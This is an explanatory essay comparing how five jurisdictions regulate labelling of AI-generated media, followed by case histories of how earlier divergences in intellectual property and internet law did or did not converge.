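Suppose a hotel chain uses a large AI service to make a realistic 20-second advertisement showing invented guests on the beach at one of its resorts. The video is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, and the chain posts it in five cities.

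| | On the screen | In the file | When posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shanghai** | "AI" with the Chinese for "generated" or "synthesised", at an edge or corner of the opening frame, at least 54 pixels high, for at least two seconds | A metadata field named "AIGC", with the provider's name or code and a content number | Hotel declares that AI made the video; platform checks the metadata and adds a notice |
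| **Paris** | A clear label, at the latest when viewers first see the video | A detectable mark; under the code, signed metadata and a watermark | No duty for the platform under the AI Act |
| **Seoul** | Clear notice from the AI service that the video is AI-made | No fixed format | No duty for the hotel under the Act |
| **Mumbai** | A prominent label with no fixed size | Permanent metadata or a similar mark, with a unique identifier, where feasible | Large platform asks for a declaration and checks it |
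| **Los Angeles** | Optional | Provider's name, system and version, date and time, and a unique identifier | Platform duties begin in January 2027 |

The 54 pixels come from the Chinese standard, which requires the text's height to be at least 5 percent of the frame's shortest side. In Paris the hotel is responsible for the label because it is using AI professionally and the guests look real. A tourist who made the same video for fun would need no visible label in Paris but would still have to declare in Shanghai that it was AI-made.

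One file could probably meet the rules in all five places. The hotel could put "AI", the Chinese characters for "generated" and the English words "AI-generated" in the top right corner for the full 20 seconds. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that the EU code suggests that corner and accepts custom labels if a capitalised "AI" is the most prominent part. The hotel would therefore keep the other words at 54 pixels or more and make "AI" larger. Adding a Korean or Hindi translation would make the label easier to understand but more crowded.

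The metadata can be combined too, because a file can hold several fields. Meta, Apple and Google use a field maintained by IPTC, a standards body for news media, and IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* describes it as the global standard. China's "AIGC" field is different, but nothing in the Chinese standard seems to forbid a file from containing both.

The EU and Chinese duties conflict most awkwardly after a file is uploaded. Under the EU code, providers digitally sign the metadata so that later changes can be detected. A platform in Shanghai must add its own name and a content number to the metadata. If someone reposts that copy in Paris, the signature may no longer match the file, and checking software could report tampering even though the platform had only followed Chinese law. Engineers could avoid this by leaving the Chinese field outside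 the signature or signing the file again.

A single file for all five cities would have to carry a visible label, even if the hotel didn't want one in Los Angeles, where it is free to refuse it. No file can meet all the legal requirements, because the hotel must still make its declarations and the AI service must offer detection tools in the EU and California.

### Compliance and survival

The European Commission listed 266 signatories to the EU code on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo have signed the part for providers, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, xAI and Midjourney are not on that list. Companies that have not signed can comply with the law in other ways, and a signature does not prove compliance.

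Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reported visible changes as soon as the rules took effect. Zhipu AI's chatbot displayed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to copied text, and platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu introduced their own measures. These examples show that large companies responded, but not how much AI content remains unlabelled.

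Before the EU duties began, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025). They judged that only 38 percent had adequate machine-readable marking and only 18 percent had adequate deepfake labels. These percentages count a small app and a market leader equally, so the share of all AI images with a mark could be much higher or lower.

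A mark also helps viewers only if platforms read it. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported an audit of 516 AI-made posts on large platforms. The platforms had correctly labelled about 30 percent of them, even though several of the companies had promised to label such content. The audit measured voluntary practice, so a similar one now would be a better test of the laws.

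A determined person can attack watermarks, even though they are meant to survive where metadata does not. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) presents a tool that disrupts watermarks without knowing how a particular scheme works. Against the sturdier schemes, which alter the structure of an image, it cut the best detection rate to 43 percent, so a platform relying on such a watermark would miss at least 57 of every 100 attacked images. Ordinary reposting does much less damage, so the figure is more relevant to fraud than to everyday sharing.

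The AI Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. IPTC says no existing method meets all four criteria. Fact-checkers have had to upload a suspicious image to each AI company's detector, and the EU code of practice gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this. Some companies have begun to share tools. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among the partners of Google, which makes the SynthID watermark. If most big providers adopt a few common watermarks, detection will become easier even where laws still differ.

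### Labels as compelled speech

The free-speech objection to mandatory labels is that they let the government dictate part of what a person says. A label may also discredit a truthful message. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy even when it was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false, but it still harms honest speakers who obey the rule.

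American courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require disclosures in commerce. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, a government can require the disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The label "AI made this video" seems to meet that test in the hotel's advertisement. Political speech and satire receive much stronger protection.

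*Kohls v. Bonta* tested AB 2839, a Californian law on election deepfakes. The law restricted deceptive election content and exempted satire only if it carried a label in text as large as the largest text elsewhere in the video. Christopher Kohls had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice, and the label would have filled the screen. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, finding that such a label would overwhelm the joke. He left a requirement for audio-only content in place until he struck the law down in August 2025.

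The ruling came from a trial judge and concerned a different law from the AI Transparency Act. That Act is probably easier to defend, because it makes companies embed a mark that viewers do not see and lets users decide whether to add a visible label. This also makes the Act less useful to someone who watches a fake video without checking the file. A stricter American law on visible labels would inform more viewers but be more likely to fail in court, so the United States may find it hard to copy the Chinese or European rules in full.

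EU law tries to avoid the problem in *Kohls* with a lighter duty for evidently satirical or artistic works. A deepfake in such a work still needs a disclosure, but one that does not hamper people's enjoyment of the work. The European Commission applies this strictly, so the normal rule applies if the audience might not recognise the satire. A parody as realistic as Kohls's could therefore need a plain label in the EU, though not one that fills the screen.

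### Whether the laws have the same purpose

Labels can serve at least three purposes: informing consumers, helping to prevent fraud, and helping a government control speech. A visible notice may be enough to inform an honest advertiser's customers, but a fraudster will leave it off, so fraud prevention depends more on marks that are hard to remove and on platforms that look for them. To control speech, a government needs to know who made the content and have the power to remove it.

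The official purposes of the European and Chinese labelling rules overlap. The European Commission lists impersonation, manipulation, fraud and harm to democratic processes among the risks that labels should reduce. Chinese regulators had similar problems in mind. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes videos in which a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, complained about traffic and insulted people. The videos drew more than 120 million views and involved the kind of impersonation that European labels are also meant to reduce.

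The details differ more. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires providers to share labelling information to support action against crime, and to record who receives content without a visible label. The EU code discourages putting privacy-sensitive information in metadata. When India adopted its labelling duties, it also gave platforms three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful content after an official order. Tracing and removal can help stop fraud, but a government can also use them against its critics.

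Two videos show how the purposes of labelling differ. The first shows a fake finance director telling an employee to transfer money. All five governments would want the employee to know that it is fake, and a common marking format would help them all. The second is a parody of a country's own leader, clearly labelled as AI-made. If governments aimed only to inform viewers, the label would be enough for the video to stay up. The First Amendment would very probably protect it in the United States, and it would generally be lawful in France. It might well be removed in China despite the label, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require content to uphold "core socialist values".

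That difference comes mainly from other speech laws. European law also bans some content even if it is labelled, including some forms of defamation and intimate deepfakes made without consent. But the difference means that agreement on the form of labels hides a disagreement about political speech, though the agreement also reflects a real common interest in stopping fraud. A fact-checker in Paris could use the content number in a file's metadata to trace a fake video to the AI service that made it, and the police in Shanghai could compare the same number with the service's records to look for the person who asked for the video.

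## What became of earlier splits in intellectual property law?

The disagreements over AI are only a few years old, so their outcomes are still unknown. Intellectual property law offers five useful comparisons whose outcomes are known: the disagreements over American membership of the Berne Convention, copyright in software, the layouts of computer chips, databases that took money but no creativity to compile, and authors' personal rights in works they have sold. Governments settled the first three, at least formally, but the other two remain largely unresolved. Much of the settlement came through the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect with the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 1 January 1995.

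### The United States outside Berne

The Berne Convention of 1886 replaced a patchwork of copyright treaties between pairs of European countries. Its members later raised its standards. In 1908 they banned formalities, which are steps an author must take to get copyright, such as registering a work or printing a notice. In 1948 they made the fifty-year term after the author's death compulsory.

The United States stayed out of the Berne Convention for more than a century. Its first copyright act, in 1790, had expressly allowed Americans to reprint foreign works, and publishers sold cheap editions of British novels without paying the novelists. An 1891 law gave foreigners copyright, but only if their own country did the same for Americans and, for books, if printers set the type in the United States. American authors could also lose their copyright by leaving the notice off published copies,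 a rule Berne did not allow.

The United States lost fairly little by staying out of the Berne Convention. An American publisher could get Berne protection by releasing a book in Canada on the same day as at home. From 1955 the United States also belonged to the Universal Copyright Convention, a weaker treaty whose drafters had tried to require as few changes to American law as possible.

By the 1980s the United States had a trade surplus in films, music, books and software. One estimate put its losses to piracy in just ten countries at more than $1.3 billion in 1984. American negotiators were pressing other governments for stronger copyright. But officials in Singapore and South Korea repeatedly asked why the United States had not itself joined the Berne Convention, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Berne Convention Implementation Act of 1988* (1988). South Korea then chose a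 weaker convention. Joining Berne would also protect American works in 24 more countries and help the United States argue for copyright rules in world trade talks.

Congress changed only what it thought the Berne Convention clearly required. The law was meant to help exporters of culture, and *How and Why the U.S. Finally Joined the Berne International Copyright Convention* reports that President Reagan signed it at the Beverly Hilton Hotel in front of members of the artistic community. The copyright notice became optional on 1 March 1989. Owners of American works must still register them before suing in American courts, but owners of foreign works need not, because Berne governs only how a country treats works from other members.

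The split's 103-year length is a poor guide to how long negotiation takes, because Congress had no strong reason to join for most of that time. Once it began holding hearings in 1985, the change took about four years.

The Berne Convention's members had a shorter split between rich and poor countries. In 1967 a conference adopted a protocol that would have let developing countries shorten copyright protection and use works for teaching on easy terms. No developed country would ratify it, and developing countries threatened to leave. A 1971 compromise gave them narrower rights to license translations and reprints without the owner's consent. The US House Judiciary Committee reported that, by 1988, only a handful of countries had declared they would use these rights and none had issued a licence. The compromise kept the convention together but did little to make foreign books cheaper.

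### Copyright in software

In 1978 an American commission recommended protecting computer programs by copyright, while WIPO published model rules for a separate software right with a shorter term than copyright. Congress adopted the commission's recommendation in 1980. Japan's trade ministry later proposed a fifteen-year right under which the government could force owners to license their programs. The proposal would have suited Japanese companies that wanted to build on American software. Japan's cultural agency preferred copyright.

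Courts also disagreed about whether copyright covered software. Apple sued companies that sold copies of its Apple II computer in the United States and Australia. In August 1983 an American appeals court held that copyright covered Apple's operating programs, even as machine code stored in a chip. That December a judge in Sydney held that some of the same programs were not literary works and had no copyright. This split was more direct than the one between *Thaler* and *Li*, the American and Chinese image cases of 2023, because the plaintiff and much of the evidence were the same. It soon ended. An Australian appeals court reversed the Sydney ruling in May 1984, and Parliament amended the Copyright Act within weeks. Australia's highest court later agreed with the Sydney judge about the old law, but by then the amended Act protected programs.

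Japan chose copyright for computer programs in 1985, after heavy American pressure. The European Community followed with a directive in 1991, and TRIPS then required WTO members to protect programs as literary works under the Berne Convention.

Copyright was more practical than a new right because existing treaties automatically extended protection to foreign programs once a country classified programs as literary works. A separate right would have needed a new treaty. American companies also liked copyright's long term and lack of compulsory licences.

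Countries still differ over how far copyright in programs extends. The EU's top court held in 2012 that it does not cover a program's functions or its programming language. In 2021 the US Supreme Court let Google reuse about 11,500 lines of Oracle's code as fair use, without deciding whether copyright covered them. The common rule established that programs have copyright, but courts still decide separately what a competitor may copy.

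### Chip designs and reciprocity

A chip's layout is the three-dimensional pattern of its circuits. In the early 1980s American manufacturers complained that a competitor could copy a design that had cost over $1 million in a few months for about $100,000. Most layouts were not inventive enough to patent, and copyright did not normally cover useful objects. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 8 November 1984 therefore created a new ten-year right in layouts.

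The act used reciprocity instead of national treatment. Foreign companies generally got protection for chips first sold abroad only if their government protected American chips. The Commerce Department could grant temporary protection while a country made good-faith progress towards a law, if its companies were not pirating chips.

Japan passed a chip law on 31 May 1985, less than seven months after the American one. The European Community adopted a directive in December 1986 and gave its members until November 1987 to implement it. Ralph Oman, who ran the US Copyright Office, testified in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987) that sixteen foreign countries had qualified for temporary protection by February 1987. Congress credited the reciprocity rule with substantial progress in foreign law in *Public Law 100-159* (1987).

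That credit seems deserved in the case of countries that had their own chip industries. Japanese owners held 481, or 38 percent, of the 1,263 layouts that the Copyright Office registered in 1985. They would have lost a great deal if Japan had refused to reciprocate.

Reciprocity gave other countries much less reason to act. Suppose that copying foreign chips saves a country's companies $10 million a year. If American protection is worth $30 million a year to its designers, the country gains by passing a chip law. If it has few designers and the protection is worth only $1 million, it is better off refusing. Oman said the hardest countries to persuade were India and Brazil, which had small chip industries and hoped to build larger ones. Goldberg (1993), in *Global Dimensions of Intellectual Property Rights in Science and Technology*, listed the difficulty of extending protection internationally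 as one of the act's shortcomings.

Governments then tried a treaty, which a WIPO conference in Washington adopted on 26 May 1989, but the United States and Japan, the two largest chip producers, voted against it. They objected to its eight-year minimum term and to a clause that let governments license a layout without its owner's consent. According to the notes to WIPO's *Treaty on Intellectual Property in Respect of Integrated Circuits* (1989), the United States had also proposed stronger enforcement, under which the members could authorise suspending the treaty's benefits for a country that ignored a ruling.

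The *Washington Treaty on Intellectual Property in Respect of Integrated Circuits* needed five ratifications to take effect, but WIPO lists only three, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Egypt and Saint Lucia. Most countries at the conference had no chip industry, so they could outvote the main producers, but the treaty was worth little without them.

TRIPS copied the Washington Treaty's main provisions but dropped the disputed licensing clause, raised the minimum term to ten years and added stricter limits on compulsory licences. The WTO text shows that TRIPS also uses the treaty's criteria to decide which foreigners qualify for protection, although the treaty has never taken effect. When asked in 2016 whether Britain would join the treaty, officials replied that they had no plans to and that TRIPS already required Britain to protect chip layouts (UK government, *Washington Treaty*, 2016).

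By then few companies used the right. Registrations in Germany fell from 867 in 1999 to 29 in 2012, and American courts have decided very few cases. Modern layouts are hard to copy, and a competitor can often change one enough to avoid infringement. Of the five cases, countries converged fastest in this one, but on one of the least useful rules. Agreement may have been easy partly because companies in most countries had little to lose.

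### Databases and a refusal

The test case for copyright in databases involved a telephone book. Feist, an American publisher, copied 1,309 listings from a rural phone company's directory, including four fictitious ones that the company had planted to catch copiers. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled for Feist, holding that the Constitution requires some creativity for copyright and that the effort of collecting names and numbers in alphabetical order was not enough.

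The EU took the opposite approach in 1996. Its Database Directive harmonised copyright in creative databases and added a right for databases that took substantial investment to compile. The European Commission's *Staff working document and executive summary on the evaluation of the Directive* (2018) gives collections of legal cases and listings of advertisements as examples. The right lasts fifteen years, and a substantial new investment can start another term.

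Like the American chip act, the directive withheld the new right from foreigners unless their country had an agreement with the EU. This time the threat did not persuade the United States to create a matching right. American publishers could qualify through a genuine European subsidiary, and their industry was doing well without the right at home. Scientists, librarians and companies that reused data argued that such a right would restrict access to facts. The US government at first backed a database treaty, but its support faded, and the WIPO conference of December 1996 adopted two other treaties without taking up the database text. The House of Representatives passed a database bill in 1998, but it never became law, and later bills failed too.

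European experience gave Congress little reason to reconsider. A 2005 European Commission evaluation, quoted in EDRi's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases*, called the economic impact of the EU's database right "unproven". Companies liked the right more than the production figures suggest. Pinsent Masons' *Should Europe repeal its database law* reports that most respondents to the Commission's survey who had a view felt well protected, though only 101 of 500 companies and organisations replied. A later study for the Commission, discussed in Communia's *Database Directive Study* (2018), called the right effective protection and said companies often used it alongside contracts and technical barriers. Both findings may be correct, because owners can value a right that doesn't increase the number of databases.

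The gap has narrowed slightly. TRIPS requires protection for databases with a creative selection or arrangement, which American law already provided. In September 2025, the EU's database right stopped covering data that connected products generate, such as readings from a car's sensors. But thirty years after the EU created that right, the United States still has no equivalent.

### Moral rights on paper

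Moral rights let authors claim credit for their work and object to changes that harm their reputation, even after they have sold the copyright. Members of the Berne Convention added these rights in 1928, as Article 6bis. The United States had no general moral rights law when it prepared to join, and the subject dominated the hearings.

Film directors asked Congress for a strong new right. The Motion Picture Association of America and IBM wanted the United States to join Berne but said existing law was enough, while magazine publishers opposed joining because they feared that courts would expand authors' rights. The House Judiciary Committee sided with the studios and IBM, concluding that laws on defamation, contracts, privacy and false designation of origin together met Berne's requirement. Congress wrote into the statute that joining would neither expand nor reduce these rights. WIPO's director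 general agreed that no new statute was necessary.

French and American law still differed considerably on moral rights after both countries had joined the Berne Convention. John Huston directed *The Asphalt Jungle* in black and white, and an American company that later owned the copyright had it colourised. American law gave Huston's heirs no good way to object. They sued in France to stop a television channel from showing the colour version, and in 1991 the country's highest civil court held that French moral rights applied even though the film was American.

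Congress gave some painters and sculptors limited moral rights in 1990, but in 2003 the Supreme Court weakened one of the laws Congress had relied on in 1988. The Court held that the federal ban on false designation of origin did not generally require a company to credit the author of material it reused. Other countries could do little about this through the WTO, because the United States had insisted on leaving moral rights out of the obligations that TRIPS took from Berne.

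In *Copyright Office Releases Moral Rights Report* (2019), Karyn Temple, then head of the US Copyright Office, called the American system of moral rights a "patchwork", though she thought it still gave important protections. Authors Alliance had asked for formal recognition of these rights in American copyright law, as it recalls in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Report on Moral Rights* (2019). The office's full study, *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity*, instead suggested that Congress consider amendments to improve parts of the patchwork.

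### How TRIPS worked

TRIPS combined mechanisms that earlier treaties had lacked or used only in part. It sets minimum standards, which countries may exceed, for copyright, patents, trademarks, chip layouts and several other subjects. It also requires countries to provide courts and procedures through which owners can enforce their rights.

Governments also had to accept the WTO's intellectual property rules as part of a single package, so a country could not refuse them and keep the rules on access to foreign markets. In the chip example, a country with few designers lost $9 million a year by protecting layouts. It would still sign if refusing endangered exports worth $200 million a year.

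WTO disputes go to a panel, whose ruling takes effect unless the loser appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Under the earlier trade system, the losing country could block the ruling. A country that keeps breaking the rules can face trade sanctions, sometimes on unrelated goods. Enforcement weakened after December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body no longer had enough judges to hear appeals and losing governments could stall a case by filing one.

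Finally, countries had different amounts of time to comply. Developed countries had one year, while developing countries generally had five, and up to five more to introduce patents for products they had not previously covered, such as medicines. The least developed countries originally had until 2006, and later extensions gave them until July 2034 for most of the agreement.

### Did practice follow the text?

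Some countries changed their laws quickly. In 1996 the United States and the European Community complained that Japan did not protect older foreign sound recordings for the required fifty years. Japan amended its law that December, and the parties settled in 1997.

The United States complied less fully when it lost a case. American law lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying the songwriters. A panel ruled in 2000 that most of this exemption broke TRIPS, and arbitrators put the European loss at about €1.2 million a year. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years but kept the exemption, because paying a small sum was easier for a large country than changing a law that restaurant owners liked.

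Practice varied even more among developing countries. Carolyn Deere's *The Implementation Game* (2008) found that some used the freedom TRIPS left them, while many poor French-speaking African countries adopted stricter rules than it required, and earlier than they had to. Enforcement also varied. China and the United States had accepted the same rule on software copyright, but the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, estimated that 77 percent of the software installed on personal computers in China in 2011 was unlicensed, compared with 19 percent in the United States. The group had an interest in high estimates, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from its method alone.

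### Agreement or pressure

Critics object that all this came from exporters' pressure, not agreement. In *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), the political scientist Susan Sell traces TRIPS to twelve American companies that drafted proposals with European and Japanese industry and persuaded their governments to adopt them. Records from the time support much of this. The House Judiciary Committee noted that South Korea had revised its copyright law in connection with an American unfair-trade investigation that could have led to sanctions.

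Defenders reply that developing countries received something in return. Rich countries promised to phase out textile quotas and open their farm markets somewhat, and the WTO's dispute system offered some protection against unilateral US sanctions. Some governments also hoped stronger rights would attract investment.

The two accounts are compatible, since a weak country can make a real bargain under pressure. But they lead to different expectations about enforcement. A government that wanted the rule for its own industry will probably enforce it, whereas one that accepted it to sell more textiles has reason to do the minimum. That would explain why written rules converged faster than enforcement did.

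### Years to convergence

The table shows the number of years from the first clear divergence to the year a common written rule took effect internationally. Developing countries usually had until 2000 to comply with TRIPS.

| Split | First divergence | Common written rule | Years | Channel | What stayed different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US and Berne** | 1886 | 1989 | 103 | US export interests before trade talks | Registration before suing, for American works only |
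| **Software copyright** | 1978 | 1995 | 17 | Existing copyright treaties, US pressure, then TRIPS | How much of a program others may reuse |
| **Chip layouts** | 1984 | 1995; main producers by 1987 | 11; 3 for main producers | Reciprocity, then TRIPS | Details of the laws, though few companies use them |
| **Database investment** | 1996 | None | 30 so far | Reciprocity and a draft treaty, both unsuccessful | EU right with no American equivalent |
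| **Moral rights** | 1928 | 1989 | 61 on paper; 98 so far in practice | Berne, without WTO enforcement | Much stronger rights in France than in the US |

Splits closed when a powerful exporting industry wanted the same rule abroad and a government was willing to use market access to get it. In those cases, changing the law at home was also easy, or Congress could leave out the difficult parts. No comparable American industry needed a database right, and the film studios opposed strong moral rights. Reciprocity alone does not explain why some splits closed and others did not, because it worked for chips but failed for databases.

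All five outcomes were also close to what the main American exporters wanted, including the two where national rules stayed different, so the cases are weaker evidence that rules generally converge. Software and chips reached a common rule through the same agreement, and the United States joined Berne partly to prepare for the talks that produced that agreement. The three cases of convergence are therefore closer to one trade campaign than to three independent tests.

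There is currently no such campaign for AI authorship. OpenAI claims no copyright in its systems' output, so at least one leading exporter has little reason to demand that other countries recognise such copyright. Rules on training are harder to predict because American exporters disagree about them. AI companies want freedom to copy, while film studios, publishers and record companies want to be paid. In the 1980s, by contrast, IBM and the studios made the same request to Congress.

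## What became of earlier splits in internet law?

The intellectual property disputes of the 1980s and 1990s were mostly about what exporters could sell abroad. Lawmakers dealing with the internet also had to decide what people may say online, who may collect their data and how police in different countries share evidence. These questions are closer to those raised by AI labelling and liability, and they arose in a medium where borders seemed not to matter.

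### Yahoo and the borderless web

In 1996 the legal scholars Johnson and Post argued that national laws would largely fail online, because governments could not inspect all the messages crossing their borders and users could make themselves appear to be somewhere else. They also argued that no country had the best claim to regulate a website. If Minnesota could regulate every gambling site its residents could open, Singapore and Iraq could do the same, and each site would have to obey every country's laws at once.

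In April 2000, an anti-racism league and a Jewish students' union in France sued Yahoo because its American auction site displayed Nazi objects, which French criminal law prohibited. According to the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), Yahoo argued that the site served Americans from American servers, that the First Amendment protected it, and that no technology could fully keep French users out.

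The judge asked three experts about the last point. They estimated that Yahoo could identify roughly 70 percent of French users from the numerical addresses their devices used online. About 79 percent of connections through the main French access providers used recognisably French addresses, and those providers served 87 percent of home users. Multiplying the two figures gives the estimate. Most of the remaining users were hard to locate for ordinary reasons, such as subscribing to AOL, which made them appear to be in Virginia.

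Two of the experts thought Yahoo could reach almost 90 percent by asking the remaining users to declare their nationality. The third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected that people could lie and that Yahoo would have to question users worldwide. The judge was not persuaded, because Yahoo already showed French advertisements to visitors from France, could check delivery addresses, and refused to auction human organs and live animals. He gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day of delay.

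In early 2001 Yahoo banned items that promote hateful groups from its auctions worldwide. The Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006) notes that Yahoo denied acting because of the French orders. The timing makes the denial hard to believe. However, the ban was looser than the orders, and an American judge found that *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era coins were still for sale.

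That judge ruled in November 2001 that the First Amendment prevented American courts from enforcing the French orders. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, dismissed the case by six votes to five without settling the First Amendment question. Three of the six thought the court had no power over the French groups, and the other three thought the dispute was premature because nobody was trying to collect the penalty. The Supreme Court declined to intervene that May, according to *Yahoo Inc. v. UEJF and LICRA*, a case summary from the UN's crime office (UNODC).

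Courts in two countries had considered the same website and the same orders, so this was a true split. The two countries' laws still differ, but practice converged because Yahoo changed its behaviour within months.

### The case for a bordered internet

In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu used the Yahoo case to argue that governments would rule the internet. Goldsmith had already written in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth* that the internet was no more borderless than the telephone. They argue that users depend on intermediaries, such as access providers, search engines and credit card companies, which have staff and money in particular countries. A government can threaten those companies even if it cannot find the users. Some people will evade the rules, but most will not bother, so the internet will gradually become different from country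 to country.

Better technology soon helped their case. Services for locating users had improved so much by the time the Ninth Circuit ruled that Geist (2006), in *New Yahoo Case Raises Old Questions*, called the Paris experts' evidence "woefully out-of-date". The best services could identify a user's country with 99 percent accuracy, according to Kerr (2007) in *Enforcing Law Online*.

Kerr accepts that law often works online but complains that Goldsmith and Wu never explain when it does. He lists nine examples that would support a book arguing the opposite, including that two-thirds of email was spam and that Americans gambled heavily on illegal sites. He suggests that success depends on whom a law regulates, how much compliance it needs, who is ahead technologically, and whether enforcement is affordable and politically possible. The French order was an easy case by these criteria, because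 Yahoo had a French subsidiary and blocking 90 percent of users would have achieved most of the order's aim.

Goldsmith and Wu were right that borders still matter online, but borders also let legal disagreements last. In 2002 Australia's highest court let the businessman Joseph Gutnick sue an American publisher in Australia over an article on its website, ruling that defamation happens where people download the words. In 2010 Congress barred American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments made under laws that protect speech less than American law does, so both countries could keep their own rules.

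### Who answers for what users post

Section 230, the American platform immunity law of 1996, generally protects a website from liability for a user's post, even after someone complains about it. It does not cover copyright, for which Congress created a notice-and-takedown system in 1998. Under that system, a site that hosts pirated files avoids damages if it removes them promptly once the owner complains.

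The EU chose one rule for both subjects. Its 2000 directive on electronic commerce protects a host from liability for any kind of illegal content, unless the host knows about it and fails to act quickly. It also forbids governments from making hosts monitor everything. China's rules from the same year instead required online services to stop, keep records of and report prohibited content, including material that harms the state's honour or interests. In 2006 China added a takedown system for copyright that closely resembled the American one.

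Suppose a user posts a pirated song on a forum, along with a false claim that a restaurant poisons its customers. In the United States, the EU and China, the forum is safest if it removes the song when the copyright owner complains. If the restaurant complains, an American forum can leave the claim up, but a European or Chinese forum risks liability if it does. If the post also attacks the Chinese leadership, a Chinese forum may have to delete it without waiting for a complaint.

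American negotiators promoted both of their country's rules, but they started with copyright. According to Balkinization (2018), a law blog, the Clinton adviser Ira Magaziner wanted governments in the 1990s to leave the internet alone, except to give intellectual property "strong protection". Trade agreements with Singapore, Chile, Australia, South Korea and others therefore required takedown systems, but compliance varied. Chile's 2010 law requires hosts to remove a file only after a court order, and Australia left most commercial platforms outside its system.

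Rules like Section 230 entered American trade agreements only in 2020, in deals with Canada and Mexico and with Japan. Japan could keep its existing law under a side letter. By then Congress had begun to narrow the immunity, starting with a 2018 law on sex trafficking. A 2025 law gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent.

The EU has moved further from the US approach. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the old protection for hosts but requires platforms to explain removals and hear appeals. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to society, such as threats to elections. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The transatlantic split over users' speech is now thirty years old and in some respects wider than when it began.

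### Data protection laws and surveillance

Data protection laws have spread much further. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. The EU harmonised its members' laws in 1995 and restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. In 2016 it adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or track their behaviour there.

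Most countries now have a data privacy law. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, counted 172 by March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted such laws since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, give a lower figure, perhaps partly because some enacted laws had yet to take effect.

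Many countries copied the EU's data protection law, partly because they shared its concerns and partly to keep data flowing from Europe, according to the think tank CEPA. Albania's law of December 2024 explicitly follows the GDPR. But similar statutes do not guarantee similar protection, and by early 2026 the European Commission had recognised fewer than twenty foreign jurisdictions as protecting data adequately. China's 2021 law borrows heavily from the GDPR while leaving the state wide access to data. The United States relies on state laws and rules for particular industries, and Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes new American limits on sending sensitive data to rival countries.

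The EU and the United States have tried to bridge their differences with arrangements under which American companies promise to follow European principles. The first dates from 2000. The EU's top court struck it down in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The court struck down the replacement in 2020 because American intelligence agencies could collect more data than was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge them. A lower EU court upheld a third arrangement in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

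Companies that changed their own practices to satisfy the EU still could not change what the National Security Agency was allowed to collect. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States. American officials have complained of a double standard, with some justification, because the GDPR does not cover the work of European countries' own intelligence agencies.

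*Google v. CNIL* tested how far European privacy law reaches. Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask search engines to remove certain results for their names. CNIL, the French data regulator, ordered Google to remove such results worldwide and fined it €100,000 when it refused. Google had removed them from its European sites and offered to hide them from anyone searching from the country concerned. In September 2019 the EU's top court held that EU law required removal throughout the EU but not elsewhere, since many countries balance privacy and access to information differently. Google also had to prevent or seriously discourage users in the EU from finding the links on its foreign sites. Separating users by location helped Google avoid a worldwide duty, although Yahoo had told a French judge 19 years earlier that it could not reliably distinguish French users from others.

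The court added, however, that EU law did not forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide removal after weighing the interests involved. Nine days later it held that EU law also allows judges to order Facebook to remove a defamatory post worldwide, as long as they respect international law.

### Digital locks and domain names

The two WIPO treaties of December 1996 were early attempts to agree on internet rules before national laws diverged. One covers authors and the other performers and record producers. Both give owners control over putting works online for on-demand access. They also require countries to protect digital locks, such as the encryption on a DVD. The treaties took effect in 2002, and each now has more than 110 members.

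Countries joined the treaties at different times. The United States passed its law in 1998, while China joined in 2007, Canada in 2014 and India in 2018. They also disagree about what the treaties' phrase "adequate legal protection" requires. American law generally forbids breaking a digital lock on a film even for a lawful purpose, apart from exemptions that officials review every three years. Indian law punishes people who break such a lock only if they intend to infringe copyright. A lecturer who unlocks a DVD to show students a lawful clip therefore needs an exemption in the United States but commits no offence under the Indian rule.

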